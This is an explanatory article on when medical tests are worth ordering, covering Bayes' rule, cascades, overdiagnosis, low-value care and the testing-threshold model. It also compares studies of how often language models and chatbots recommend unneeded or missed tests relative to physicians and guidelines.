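# AI diagnostic tools and medical tests: over-ordering, under-ordering and rules for allocating resources

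## When is a medical test worth ordering?

A medical test, or investigation, is anything a clinician does to find or rule out a disease, such as a blood test, scan, heart tracing or biopsy. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put the number of tests in the United States at more than 14 billion a year. Doctors and, to a lesser degree, whoever paid the bill used to decide which tests to order. AI systems now influence that decision too.

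The most visible AI diagnostic tools are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. A doctor or a patient describes a case, and the model proposes what to do next. *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a post on the blog Common Sense Family Doctor, summarises a study of one such assistant, OpenEvidence. More than 950,000 US clinicians sent it over 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and 51.9% of the queries concerned a decision about a specific patient. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' own.

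Other software marks suspicious patches on mammograms or lung scans, which may lead a radiologist to call the patient back for a biopsy. Risk scores use patients' records to rank people by how likely they are to have a disease, so that a clinic can test the most likely cases first. Insurers use AI in prior authorisation, where they check before care begins whether they will pay for it. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* describes a trial of this in six states by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Private technology companies run the checks and can receive a share of the savings from the services they refuse.

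Any of these tools can over-order or under-order tests. Over-ordering means recommending tests that should not be done, which leads to false alarms, needless treatment and cost. Under-ordering means omitting or delaying tests that the patient needs. Judging whether a tool does either requires a standard for which tests are worth doing, and a test's accuracy does not provide that standard.

### What a positive result means

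Two numbers describe how accurate a test is: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Even when a test scores 90% on both, how close a positive result comes to proof depends on the pre-test probability, which is the chance, before testing, that the patient has the disease.

Among 1,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 1%, 10 have the disease, and the test picks up 9 of them. The other 990 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, so 99 of them also test positive. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are true, so a patient who tests positive on this 90% accurate test has an 8.3% chance of being ill. A negative result is much more reliable, since only 1 of the 892 patients who test negative has the disease.

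The general formula is Bayes' rule. With p for the pre-test probability, the chance of disease after a positive result is

(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Among 1,000 people with a pre-test probability of 20%, the test gives 180 true positives and 80 false positives, so a positive result now means a 69% chance of disease, even though the test is the same. The radiologist Davenport (2026), in *Why More Medical Testing Doesn't Always Make Us Healthier*, makes this point about whole-body MRI, which companies sell directly to the public. The scan is much more likely to help a person with a genetic syndrome that causes cancer than an average customer. No medical guideline recommends it for the general population.

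Running several tests at once makes a false positive more likely. If a healthy person has ten unrelated tests, each 90% specific, the chance of at least one false positive is 65%. Running tests in sequence reduces false positives. Suppose a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, goes only to the 108 patients who tested positive. About 8 of the 9 sick patients test positive again, but only about 10 of the 99 healthy ones do, so a double positive means a 45% chance of disease. However, the two tests together miss about 2 of the 10 sick patients, while the first test alone missed 1. Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive general formulas for the best sequence in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. They find that cheap and harmless tests tend to belong first, especially those that are rarely positive when each positive would lead to another test. Their formulas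 assume that the errors of different tests are independent, though they acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice.

### How well doctors judge the chances

Medical schools teach all of this, but doctors do it badly. Morgan and colleagues told 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training, that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They then asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. The test gives about 50 false positives for every true positive, so the correct answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

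Respondents did no better with realistic cases. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, while the evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate rose to 50%, but the true figure is between 3% and 9%. Most of the error came from the pre-test estimate. Some came from reading too much into the result, because respondents treated a positive exercise test of the heart as if it multiplied the odds of disease by about 21, while research supports a multiplier between 2 and 2.7.

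Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, asked 414 family doctors in Istanbul adapted questions and got the same 95% where the correct answer was 2%. In 13 of the 18 clinical estimates, the doctors' median was more than ten times too high. So the problem is probably not specific to American training.

In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 78.1% of respondents said they would treat a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain for heart disease after a positive exercise test, when her chance of having it was between 2% and 11%. Although these are paper exercises, such answers make it hard to believe that doctors who cannot put a number on a hunch still act sensibly on it.

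### Cascades and overdiagnosis

A test affects a patient mostly through what people do about the result. A cascade is the chain of calls, visits, further tests and treatments that one finding sets off. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, asked US internists (specialists in adult medicine) about cascades that began with something the doctor had not been looking for. Of the 376 in the final sample, 99.4% had seen one and 86.7% said that one had harmed a patient of theirs, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or the bills; 15.6% reported physical harm. But 90.9% also remembered a cascade that had turned up something important and treatable, such as a cancer. Fruitless cascades were about twice as common, with 31.1% of the doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 14.8% for useful ones. These proportions are rough because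 they rely on doctors' recollections and the survey's response rate was 44.7%.

*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used insurance claims to study heart tracings that older Americans without known heart disease had before cataract surgery. Good evidence shows that routine testing before this operation does not improve outcomes. About 16% of the 12,408 patients who had the tracing then had a possible follow-up event, most often another heart test. Some of those events would have happened anyway. Subtracting the rate among 97,775 patients who had surgery without a tracing left between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients. Nationally, the tracings cost Medicare about $3.3 million a year, and the follow-up cost up to $35 million.

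The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test for prostate cancer, leads to a longer chain of follow-up care. US guidelines advise against it as a routine screen in men of 70 and over. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, found that 384,058 of 995,442 men of that age in private Medicare plans had one between 2016 and 2018. Half of the men tested had another PSA test, 5.5% had a biopsy and 2.4% had their prostate removed. Each dollar spent on the first test led to six more dollars spent on follow-up, and surgery accounted for two thirds of that follow-up spending.

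Over the following year, however, total health spending rose by $310 less among the men who had the test than among those who did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that too few men received the expensive treatments to affect the total, and that the groups may have differed in ways their adjustments missed. Either way, the six-to-one ratio applies only to prostate care and does not show that the test raised total health spending.

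A cascade can also end in a correct diagnosis that does the patient no good. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike in a false alarm, the biopsy correctly shows cancer, but treatment has no future harm to prevent, so the patient gets only the side effects, anxiety and bills. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that nobody can tell at the time of diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed, so doctors manage everyone alike. Davenport gives small thyroid and kidney masses as examples, and says the trouble with finding them is that "it's terrifically hard to unsee something."

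No one can identify which individual patients were overdiagnosed, so the evidence has to be statistical. The usual sign is that diagnoses rise while deaths stay flat. The American Gastroenterological Association's *What If Early Cancer Rise Isn't What It Seems?* reports an analysis of the eight cancers with the fastest-rising rates among Americans under 50. Diagnoses had roughly doubled since 1992, but the combined death rate was 5.9 per 100,000 in both 1992 and 2022. That pattern fits overdiagnosis, but better treatment could also produce it by offsetting a real rise in disease.

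The case is stronger for thyroid cancer. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* uses a simulation of the US population and estimates that, even allowing for a true increase in risk, between 72% and 94% of papillary cancers diagnosed from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnosed. That is more than half a million people, most of them women. For well-resourced regions, the review *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites estimates of almost half of men's cases and more than 80% of women's. The methods differ and the exact share is uncertain, but all of these estimates are large.

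### How much low-value testing doctors order

Low-value care is a test or treatment whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify its harms and cost. The term has a narrow and a broader definition. The narrow one, in *Understanding healthcare efficiency*, a review of the vocabulary, covers care that brings the patient little or no benefit, or more risk than benefit. The broader one adds care that helps the patient, but not enough to justify the extra money, so a test can easily count as low-value even when its benefit to the patient outweighs its risk.

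Most American counts use the narrow sense, and the numbers are still high. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists, published the most recent large count in July 2026. Its researchers measured how often Medicare patients received 25 services that rarely help anyone, such as vitamin D tests for no specific reason and head scans for uncomplicated headache. They then compared those rates with the doctors' scores on ABIM's continuing test of medical knowledge. The sample included 7,089 internists and 898,365 patients aged 67 or older, according to HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026).

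Patients whose doctors scored higher on ABIM's knowledge assessment were slightly less likely to receive low-value services. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that, over a year, 31% of patients with doctors in the bottom quarter of scores received at least one such service, against 28.6% of patients with doctors in the top quarter. The gap was widest for diagnostic and preventive tests (10.4% against 8.7%) and narrow for imaging (13.8% against 13.2%). ABIM presents this as evidence that expertise may be a powerful lever, but it also sells the examination and employs the study's lead and senior authors. Whatever the doctor's score, about 30% of patients received a low-value service. If knowing more medicine lowers that share by only 2.4 percentage points, most of the ordering must have other causes. In Ganguli and colleagues' survey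 of cascades, 43.7% of the doctors who followed up their latest unexpected finding gave local practice as a reason, and 30.8% gave fear of a lawsuit.

Estimates of spending on low-value care differ by as much as a factor of fifty. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, counted 47 services in claims from 2018 to 2020 and estimated that they cost Medicare $3.6 billion a year and patients another $800 million out of pocket. Five kinds of screening that the US Preventive Services Task Force, the national panel on prevention, recommends against made up $2.6 billion of that. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care*, repeats a common estimate of $100 billion to $225 billion a year, which covers care of every kind for the whole country. Kim and Fendrick's estimate is best read as a minimum, because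 it covers one insurer, includes only services that met strict definitions in billing codes, and leaves out all the cascades.

Some of this ordering can stop without apparent harm. Levin-Scherz describes a programme in which six Virginia health systems gave their clinicians training, money and scorecards that compared them with their peers. The share of patients who received any of nine low-value services fell by 1.1 percentage points (10.4% in relative terms) compared with 12 other systems. Adverse events did not increase, and there was no statistically significant change in spending.

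All these counts come from billing records, which include only tests that were done. They don't count patients who needed a scan but never had one.

### The two thresholds

A rule that identifies both over-ordering and under-ordering has been available since 1980. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) starts from the observation that a doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, test and act on the result, or treat straight away. The best option depends on how likely the disease is, and it changes at two probabilities that anyone can calculate.

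Without a test, the average net benefit of treatment is p × B − (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability of disease, B is the benefit of treating a person who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating a person who does not. This is positive when p is greater than H / (H + B), the treatment threshold.

Adding a test to the decision introduces its true and false positive rates, TPR and FPR, and its true and false negative rates, TNR and FNR. TPR is the test's sensitivity and TNR is its specificity. R is the burden of doing the test, whatever the result, such as the needle, the radiation and the anxious wait.

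Suppose first that p is below the treatment threshold. Without a test the doctor would leave this patient alone, so the test can do good only by catching disease. It does so with probability p × TPR, for a gain of B. With probability (1 − p) × FPR it leads to the treatment of a healthy person, for a loss of H. The net value of the test is therefore

p × TPR × B − (1 − p) × FPR × H − R

Set this to zero and solve for p, and the result is the *testing threshold*:

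(FPR × H + R) / (FPR × H + TPR × B)

Below that probability the doctor should neither test nor treat.

When p is above the treatment threshold, the doctor would otherwise treat everyone, and the test can do good only by sparing the healthy. It spares them with probability (1 − p) × TNR, for a gain of H. The loss is that it also sends some sick people away untreated, with probability p × FNR, at a cost of B each. The net value is

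(1 − p) × TNR × H − p × FNR × B − R

and it reaches zero at the *test-treatment threshold*:

(TNR × H − R) / (TNR × H + FNR × B)

Above this, the doctor should treat without testing. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* puts it, the test divides the old treatment threshold into two, and testing makes sense only between them. (Part of the idea is a good deal older than 1980. Böttcher and Felder point out that the philosopher Charles Peirce used the same expression for the value of a positive result in 1884, to work out the profit from forecasting tornadoes.)

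For a worked example, measure everything in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and the unit puts different gains and losses on one scale. Let treatment give a sick person half a QALY (B = 0.5) and cost a healthy person 0.05, or about 18 days. Let the burden of the test on the body be 0.001, about nine hours. The test is the familiar one, 90% sensitive and 90% specific. Then

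testing threshold = (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.006 / 0.455 = 1.3%

test-treatment threshold = (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.044 / 0.095 = 46.3%

The 1,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 1% fall just short of the level at which testing is worthwhile. Treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. A positive result raised these patients' chance to only 8.3%, so even those who test positive are better off without treatment. Because neither result would justify treatment, the test would not be worth doing even if it were free and painless.

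Doctors also order tests when they already think a disease is so likely that the result won't change the treatment. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave a young woman with a cough and fever an 80% chance of pneumonia before her chest X-ray. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics, so for them the X-ray could not affect the prescription. The evidence suggests the chance of pneumonia was actually 25% to 42%, and with a correct estimate the X-ray might well have been worth doing. Overestimates can also lead doctors to test patients who are very unlikely to have the disease. The survey's estimate for breast cancer was 5%, when the correct figure was 0.3%. In the worked example, that error would move a patient from well below the testing threshold to well above it.

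The formula can also account for cascades and overdiagnosis, though both are easy to forget. H should include the harm from following up false alarms. Overdiagnosis lowers B, because some people whose disease the test correctly finds gain nothing from treatment. If that were true of three in four of them, and treatment harmed those people as much as it harms a healthy person, the average benefit would drop from 0.5 to 0.0875 and the testing threshold would rise from 1.3% to 7.2%.

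*The threshold model revisited* argues that the model breaks down when the "disease" is itself the bad outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a future stroke, because the model then counts the same harm twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. The original version also left out the decision-maker's own values, which matter a lot. If a patient minds needless treatment twice as much as the example assumes, so that H is 0.1, the testing threshold rises to 2.4%.

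### Adding the price

So far R has covered only what the test does to the patient's body. Suppose the test also costs £250, and the health system will normally pay up to £25,000 for one QALY. That second figure is its cost-effectiveness threshold, and setting it is a matter of policy. At that rate £250 is worth 0.01 QALY, because the same money would buy about three and a half days of full health for somebody else. R goes up from 0.001 to 0.011, and the range in which testing makes sense shrinks from 1.3%–46.3% to 3.5%–35.8%. (The example ignores the price of the treatment. Böttcher and Felder subtract that from B and add it to H.)

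The table shows the test's value to patients, in days of full health, and the best course of action at each of five probabilities.

| Chance of disease | Value, price left out | Best action | Value, price counted | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 days | Neither test nor treat | −4.2 days | Neither test nor treat |
| 2% | +1.1 days | Test | −2.5 days | Neither test nor treat |
| 10% | +12.6 days | Test | +8.9 days | Test |
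| 40% | +2.2 days | Test | −1.5 days | Treat without testing |
| 60% | −4.7 days | Treat without testing | −8.4 days | Treat without testing |

For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, the price makes no difference to the decision. At 40%, saving on the test means the doctor treats without it, so more healthy people get treatment they don't need. If the price rose above about £880, the two thresholds would meet and the test would not be worth doing for anyone.

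The patient at 2% is the hard case. The test would give this person only about a day of healthy life on average, but that is enough that it is not low-value care on the narrow definition. It is low-value care on the broad definition, because the gain is worth about £78 at the system's rate and the test costs £250. Better evidence about p or the test's accuracy will not settle which definition to use. The patient should have the test only if a QALY is worth more than about £81,000. Any doctor or AI system that routinely recommends the test to such patients is assuming either that a QALY is worth at least that much or that money does not count, whether or not anyone chose that assumption.

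## Do language models recommend more tests than doctors order?

In October 2026, two research teams published answers that seem to conflict. In *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel and colleagues reported that LLMs' care plans cost more than three times as much as those of the treating physicians. In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and colleagues reported that LLMs almost always advised against tests and treatments that patients did not need. Both results can be true, because the teams gave the models different tasks and judged the answers against different standards. Two experiments from 2025 help show how much each difference matters.

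### What the AI plans cost

Aran and colleagues used 200 anonymised notes of outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The researchers gave each of 24 AI systems the patient's presentation and had it write a plan. Separate LLMs then listed the orders in the AI's plan and the physician's documented plan, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), which comes from a co-author's department, gives the averages as $314 a visit for the AI and $97 for the physicians. The 3.2-fold difference that Xi reported comes from this study.

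The table splits those totals. Referral costs are each total minus the cost of the tests, and the drug counts come from *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (Yesil, 2026).

| Average per visit | Physicians | 20 general-purpose LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 | 2.5 |
| Referrals to specialists | about $26 | about $138 | about 5 |
| Tests and referrals together | $97 | $314 | 3.2 |
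| New drugs (number, not priced) | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

Tests and referrals each account for about half of the extra cost. The ratio is much higher for referrals because the physicians made so few of them. Average planned spending for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599, so even the lowest average was more than twice the physicians'.

The extra testing came mainly from visits where the physician had ordered no tests, which made up 66.5% of the sample. The AI systems recommended tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. The most common additions, which Stanford Health Policy describes as "often a boilerplate panel", were a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel, a cholesterol panel, a thyroid test and haemoglobin A1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months.

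A routine panel is cheap, but it can easily lead to a series of follow-up tests. A comprehensive metabolic panel reports 14 measurements, and laboratories usually set the normal range for each so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If the measurements were independent, 51% of healthy patients would have at least one abnormal result. The actual percentage is lower because the measurements are partly correlated, but it is still high for a test that the doctor saw no reason to order. Aran and colleagues priced only the initial orders, so their $314 figure excludes the cost of any follow-up.

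Four of the 24 systems were built specifically for medicine. According to Yesil, their plans were no more restrained than those of the general-purpose models and cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians' plans.

The researchers also tried telling the models to spend less. A prompt that made them aware of costs brought the average down to 2.5 times the physicians' level, and one that asked for plans that were parsimonious but safe brought it down to 1.4 times. In dollars, that is roughly $243 and $136 a visit, so the cost-aware prompt removed about a third of the excess and the parsimonious one about four fifths. This is a large effect for an instruction that costs nothing to add. However, a lower bill could mean that the models dropped useless tests, useful ones or both, and the price alone cannot tell these apart. (Developers can also build cost into the system itself. Medical Economics'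 *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost.)

Some of the extra orders were probably right. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included something the physician had omitted, though it is unclear whether the fifth refers to whole plans or to the added orders. Either way, most of the models' additions lacked such support. Aran and colleagues compare the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

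Much older models showed a similar excess. Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was more likely than emergency physicians to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and both caught most of the patients who needed an intervention but also recommended it for many who did not.

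### Tests that guidelines advise against

Ariel, Laban and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit, based their study on Choosing Wisely, a campaign ABIM started in 2012 in which medical societies publish lists of tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests*, the researchers wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 of these recommendations. In some scenarios, the patient needed no intervention. In matched scenarios, the researchers added details that justified one, so a model that always advised against intervention would get these wrong.

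In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026), six commercial models withheld low-value tests or treatments in 94.6% of responses and wrongly advised against needed ones in only 0.6%.

The models did much worse on two topics. They recommended an unneeded electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unneeded thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small nodules that a doctor had found by chance. If each of the 15 recommendations contributed the same number of responses, these two would account for nearly nine tenths of all the over-ordering in the study, and the error rate on the other 13 would average less than 1%. The overall figure of 94.6% would then be a poor guide to individual topics, because the models would be close to perfect on most of them and unreliable on a few.

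A thyroid ultrasound can lead to further tests and eventually to surgery for an overdiagnosed papillary cancer. A 42.8% error rate for this test may therefore matter more to patients than a similar rate for a test that leads to fewer follow-up procedures.

According to Ariel, the models learned from medical literature both the rules for holding back on tests and doctors' own doubts, so they make mistakes "primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate." This fits the two weak topics but doesn't explain why the models differed so much. Laban told Swan that rates of unneeded testing on identical cases ranged from below 10% with one chatbot to 80% with another. If the models had only absorbed the same divided literature, their rates would likely be more similar. Other differences in how developers train or configure each model probably matter too.

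The researchers have yet to test whether the models hold firm when a patient insists on having the test.

### Simulated patients and ERNIE Bot

Unlike the two October studies, *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025) had a model talk to patients, played by two healthy people whom Si, Meng and colleagues had trained. This is one of the standard ways to measure the quality of primary care. The model was ERNIE Bot, a widely used Chinese chatbot made by Baidu. Each actor opened with a complaint such as chest pain or shortness of breath and answered the chatbot's questions from a fixed script. The scripted disease was either unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) or asthma, so the researchers could compare each consultation with the clinical guideline for a known diagnosis.

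One study ran 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot 3.5, the free version of the chatbot, between December 2023 and April 2024. The chatbot included the correct diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and a correct drug in 94.3%. But it requested at least one unneeded laboratory test in 91.9% and recommended at least one inappropriate drug in 57.8%. Unneeded tests were more common for angina (96.9%) than for asthma (87.0%).

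In February 2025 the researchers repeated the two cases 20 times each with primary care doctors in Luohe, China, and with each of two newer models.

| | Doctors in Luohe | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential checklist items covered | 37.1% | 20.3% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Tests requested per consultation | 2.78 | 3.09 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
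| Consultations with an unneeded test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Consultations with an inappropriate drug | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

All three models requested more tests than the doctors, but the gap is modest, from 11% more for ERNIE Bot to 77% more for DeepSeek R1. The gap in the share of consultations with an unneeded test looks far bigger, partly because a single unneeded test among five counts against the whole consultation, so anyone who orders more tests will tend to do worse. Si and colleagues found the chatbots "very comparable to physicians" in the proportion of individual tests that were unneeded.

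The doctors ordered fewer tests, but they identified the disease in only a quarter of consultations. With just 40 consultations, their true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. The chatbots' accuracy is somewhat overstated because a chatbot could list several diagnoses and get credit for any of them. If only its first answer counts, ERNIE Bot's accuracy falls from 77.3% to 55.5%, which is still more than twice the doctors' rate. A count of unneeded tests leaves out this difference in accuracy, and a patient with angina would probably rather have an unneeded blood test and the right diagnosis than neither.

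Chatbots do not order tests mainly to make up for questions they failed to ask. ERNIE Bot covered only 5.1% of the essential items for asthma. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 covered more of the checklist than the doctors did, yet they requested even more tests than ERNIE Bot.

The experiment also randomly varied six facts about the patient: sex, age (55 or 65), household wealth, type of health insurance, place of residence, and official household registration (urban or rural). Wealthier patients received an average of 3.26 tests and 4.45 drugs, compared with 2.93 tests and 3.73 drugs for poorer patients. Patients with the more generous insurance for employees also received slightly more drugs. Sex, residence and registration made no difference.

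The main difference between the age groups was in diagnosis: the chatbot was correct more often for 65-year-olds than for 55-year-olds (82.3% against 72.4%). The older patients received marginally more drugs, and Si and colleagues report no significant difference in tests. UNSW, the Australian university where several of the researchers work, therefore overstates the result for age when it says that older and wealthier patients received more intensive care.

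The evidence that household wealth changed the chatbot's recommendations is stronger for drugs than for tests. Six traits and eight outcome measures make 48 comparisons, so two or three would look statistically significant by chance alone. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in drugs (P < 0.001), but the difference in tests (P = 0.009) deserves more caution. It is also unclear which group got worse care. Most consultations included unneeded tests, and wealthier patients had no reported gain in correct diagnoses, so the chatbot may have been giving them more unneeded tests. But the script was identical apart from the patient's traits, so there was no medical reason for the number of tests to vary with household wealth.

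### GPT-4o's laboratory orders

A model can also order too little. In *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025) gave GPT-4o 15 simulated cases, ten from general practice and five from emergency care. For each case, a panel of three clinicians and one laboratory specialist sorted possible tests into essential, conditional (useful but not critical) and unnecessary. The experts rated the tests independently in three rounds, then met, and three of the four had to agree on each classification. GPT-4o chose from the same hospital menu of 1,259 tests, ten times per case under each of two prompts.

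The study measured precision, the share of the model's recommended tests that the panel also wanted, and recall, the share of the panel's tests that the model recommended. Low precision means over-ordering, and low recall means under-ordering. GPT-4o's precision was between 68% and 82%, and its recall was between 41% and 51%. By the panel's standard, up to about a third of the model's recommendations were unnecessary, and it missed about half or more of the useful tests.

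GPT-4o mostly missed conditional tests and did considerably better on essential ones, so its low recall does not mean that it overlooked half of the critical tests. Asking it to reason step by step made its overall score slightly worse. The evidence is rather limited because there were only 15 cases, GPT-4o itself wrote them, and newer models have since replaced it.

Before the panels discussed a case, two experts' test lists for it overlapped by only 41% on average, counting the tests on both lists as a share of the tests on either. GPT-4o's repeated answers were more consistent, overlapping by 62% to 67%. Anyone who grades an AI against a single doctor's orders is therefore using a standard that another doctor would have set quite differently.

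### Why the October results differ

Aran's team probably didn't just happen to test worse models. Neither Stanford Health Policy nor Swan names the versions, so the models can't be compared directly. But Aran and colleagues tested 24 systems, and even the cheapest general-purpose one cost more than twice as much as the physicians. The six models in the *Annals* study would have to be very different from all 24.

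The form of the task is a better explanation. Each *Annals* scenario turned on one recommendation, so the model had one doubtful test or treatment to judge. A model writing an open plan can go wrong on every test it might add. Suppose it recommends an unneeded test 5.4% of the time, the overall rate in the *Annals* study, and that its errors on different tests are independent. With n possible tests, the chance that the plan contains at least one unneeded test is

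1 − (1 − 0.054)ⁿ

The chance of at least one unneeded test is 46% with 11 possible tests and 79% with 28, almost exactly the range that Aran and colleagues found in visits where the physician ordered nothing. At the 28.3% error rate for electrocardiograms, the chance would be 49% with two possible tests and 81% with five. That higher rate may be more realistic for routine blood tests, which are also cheap, nearly harmless and customary. Models often add a whole panel at once, so the errors are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide. Still, a model can be right about 95% of individual tests and include something unneeded in most of its plans.

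The prompt experiment supports this too. When Aran and colleagues asked for parsimonious but safe plans, the models dropped about four fifths of the excess. They could evidently produce much leaner plans, but did not do so by default. Asking whether a low-risk patient needs a particular test may have a similar effect, because it draws attention to the reasons not to order the test.

The ERNIE Bot experiment is an even better check, because it combined an open consultation with a guideline as the standard. The three chatbots requested unneeded tests in 91.9% to 100% of consultations. If the choice of standard were the whole explanation, the models should have looked restrained, as they did in the *Annals* study. The comparison is imperfect, since the experiment covered only two diseases and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models may follow guidelines better. Johnson and Gaissmaier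 (2026) found that they agreed markedly more with the US Preventive Services Task Force, though agreement also depended on the prompt.

The result still depends heavily on the standard used. Suppose an expert panel considers 20 tests useful for a patient, and a model recommends 12, of which 9 are on the panel's list. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 45%, both within the ranges that Zayed and colleagues reported, so by the panel's standard the model mostly under-orders. But if the patient's own doctor wrote down only 4 tests, the same plan has three times as many tests as the doctor's and would count as over-ordering.

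A doctor's note is a questionable standard. The doctor may have ordered something without recording it, or may already have had a recent result. The doctor may also have been wrong to leave a test out. Zayed and colleagues cite estimates that laboratory tests are under-used more often (45%) than they are over-used (21%). But the doctor had met the patient, and could have had good reasons, not recorded in the note, for doing nothing.

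These problems are probably too small to explain the whole difference between $314 and $97 a visit. Incomplete notes could account for it on their own only if the physicians had left more than two thirds of their orders, by cost, out of the record. Even if a fifth of the extra spending was on tests and referrals that guidelines supported and the physicians should have ordered, their plans would have cost about $140 a visit with those included, and the AI's would still be 2.2 times as expensive. Disagreement among doctors is also a poor explanation, because it should make the AI's plans cheaper about as often as it makes them more expensive.

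Guidelines have a different weakness as a standard. Choosing Wisely lists tests that medical societies consider wasteful, and because the lists are public, they are very likely in the models' training data. The lists don't cover every case in which a routine test, such as a blood count, is unnecessary. Good results on the listed tests may therefore overstate how well a model handles the routine orders that made up much of Aran's excess.

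The form of the task seems to explain more of the conflict than the standard used to judge the answers does. A proper study would give the same models the same cases twice, once asking about a particular test and once asking for a plan, and mark both sets of answers against the same guidelines.

### From a recommendation to a patient

Neither October study followed patients. When a model recommended a thyroid test that the physician had not ordered, nobody ran it, so nobody knows whether it would have found a treatable disease, led to needless follow-up care or come back normal. A plan's price is also a poor measure of its value. In the threshold model's terms, Aran and colleagues measured part of the burden of testing, R, but not the probability of disease or the benefit and harm of treatment.

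The *Annals* study has a similar limit in how it measured missed care. The models wrongly advised against needed care in only 0.6% of responses, but the scenarios where care was needed already included the decisive detail. A real patient may not mention that detail unless asked, and ERNIE Bot covered only a fifth of the essential checklist. The rate of missed tests could therefore be much higher in ordinary conversations.

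Doctors also ignore a lot of AI advice. In Kenyan primary care clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that the LLM's advice had no observable effect on the clinician's decision in 917 of 1,469 encounters (62%). If US physicians accepted only 38% of the AI's extra orders, the added cost would fall from $216 to about $82 a visit, which would still nearly double the physicians' spending. This calculation assumes that doctors are as likely to follow expensive advice as any other. It also assumes that the advice they ignore is unhelpful, but in 362 of the Kenyan encounters where nothing changed, the LLM had offered guidance that would have helped.

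*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a trial at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and rated the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions so they could compare each plan with the results.

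## Does AI that reads scans lead to unneeded treatment?

Researchers have tested scan-reading software much more thoroughly than they have tested LLMs. In randomised trials, they used it in the care of tens of thousands of patients and recorded the outcomes. In colonoscopy, AI leads doctors to remove many growths that would never have caused harm. In breast screening, it finds more cancers without causing more false alarms, but nobody yet knows how many of those extra cancers needed treatment.

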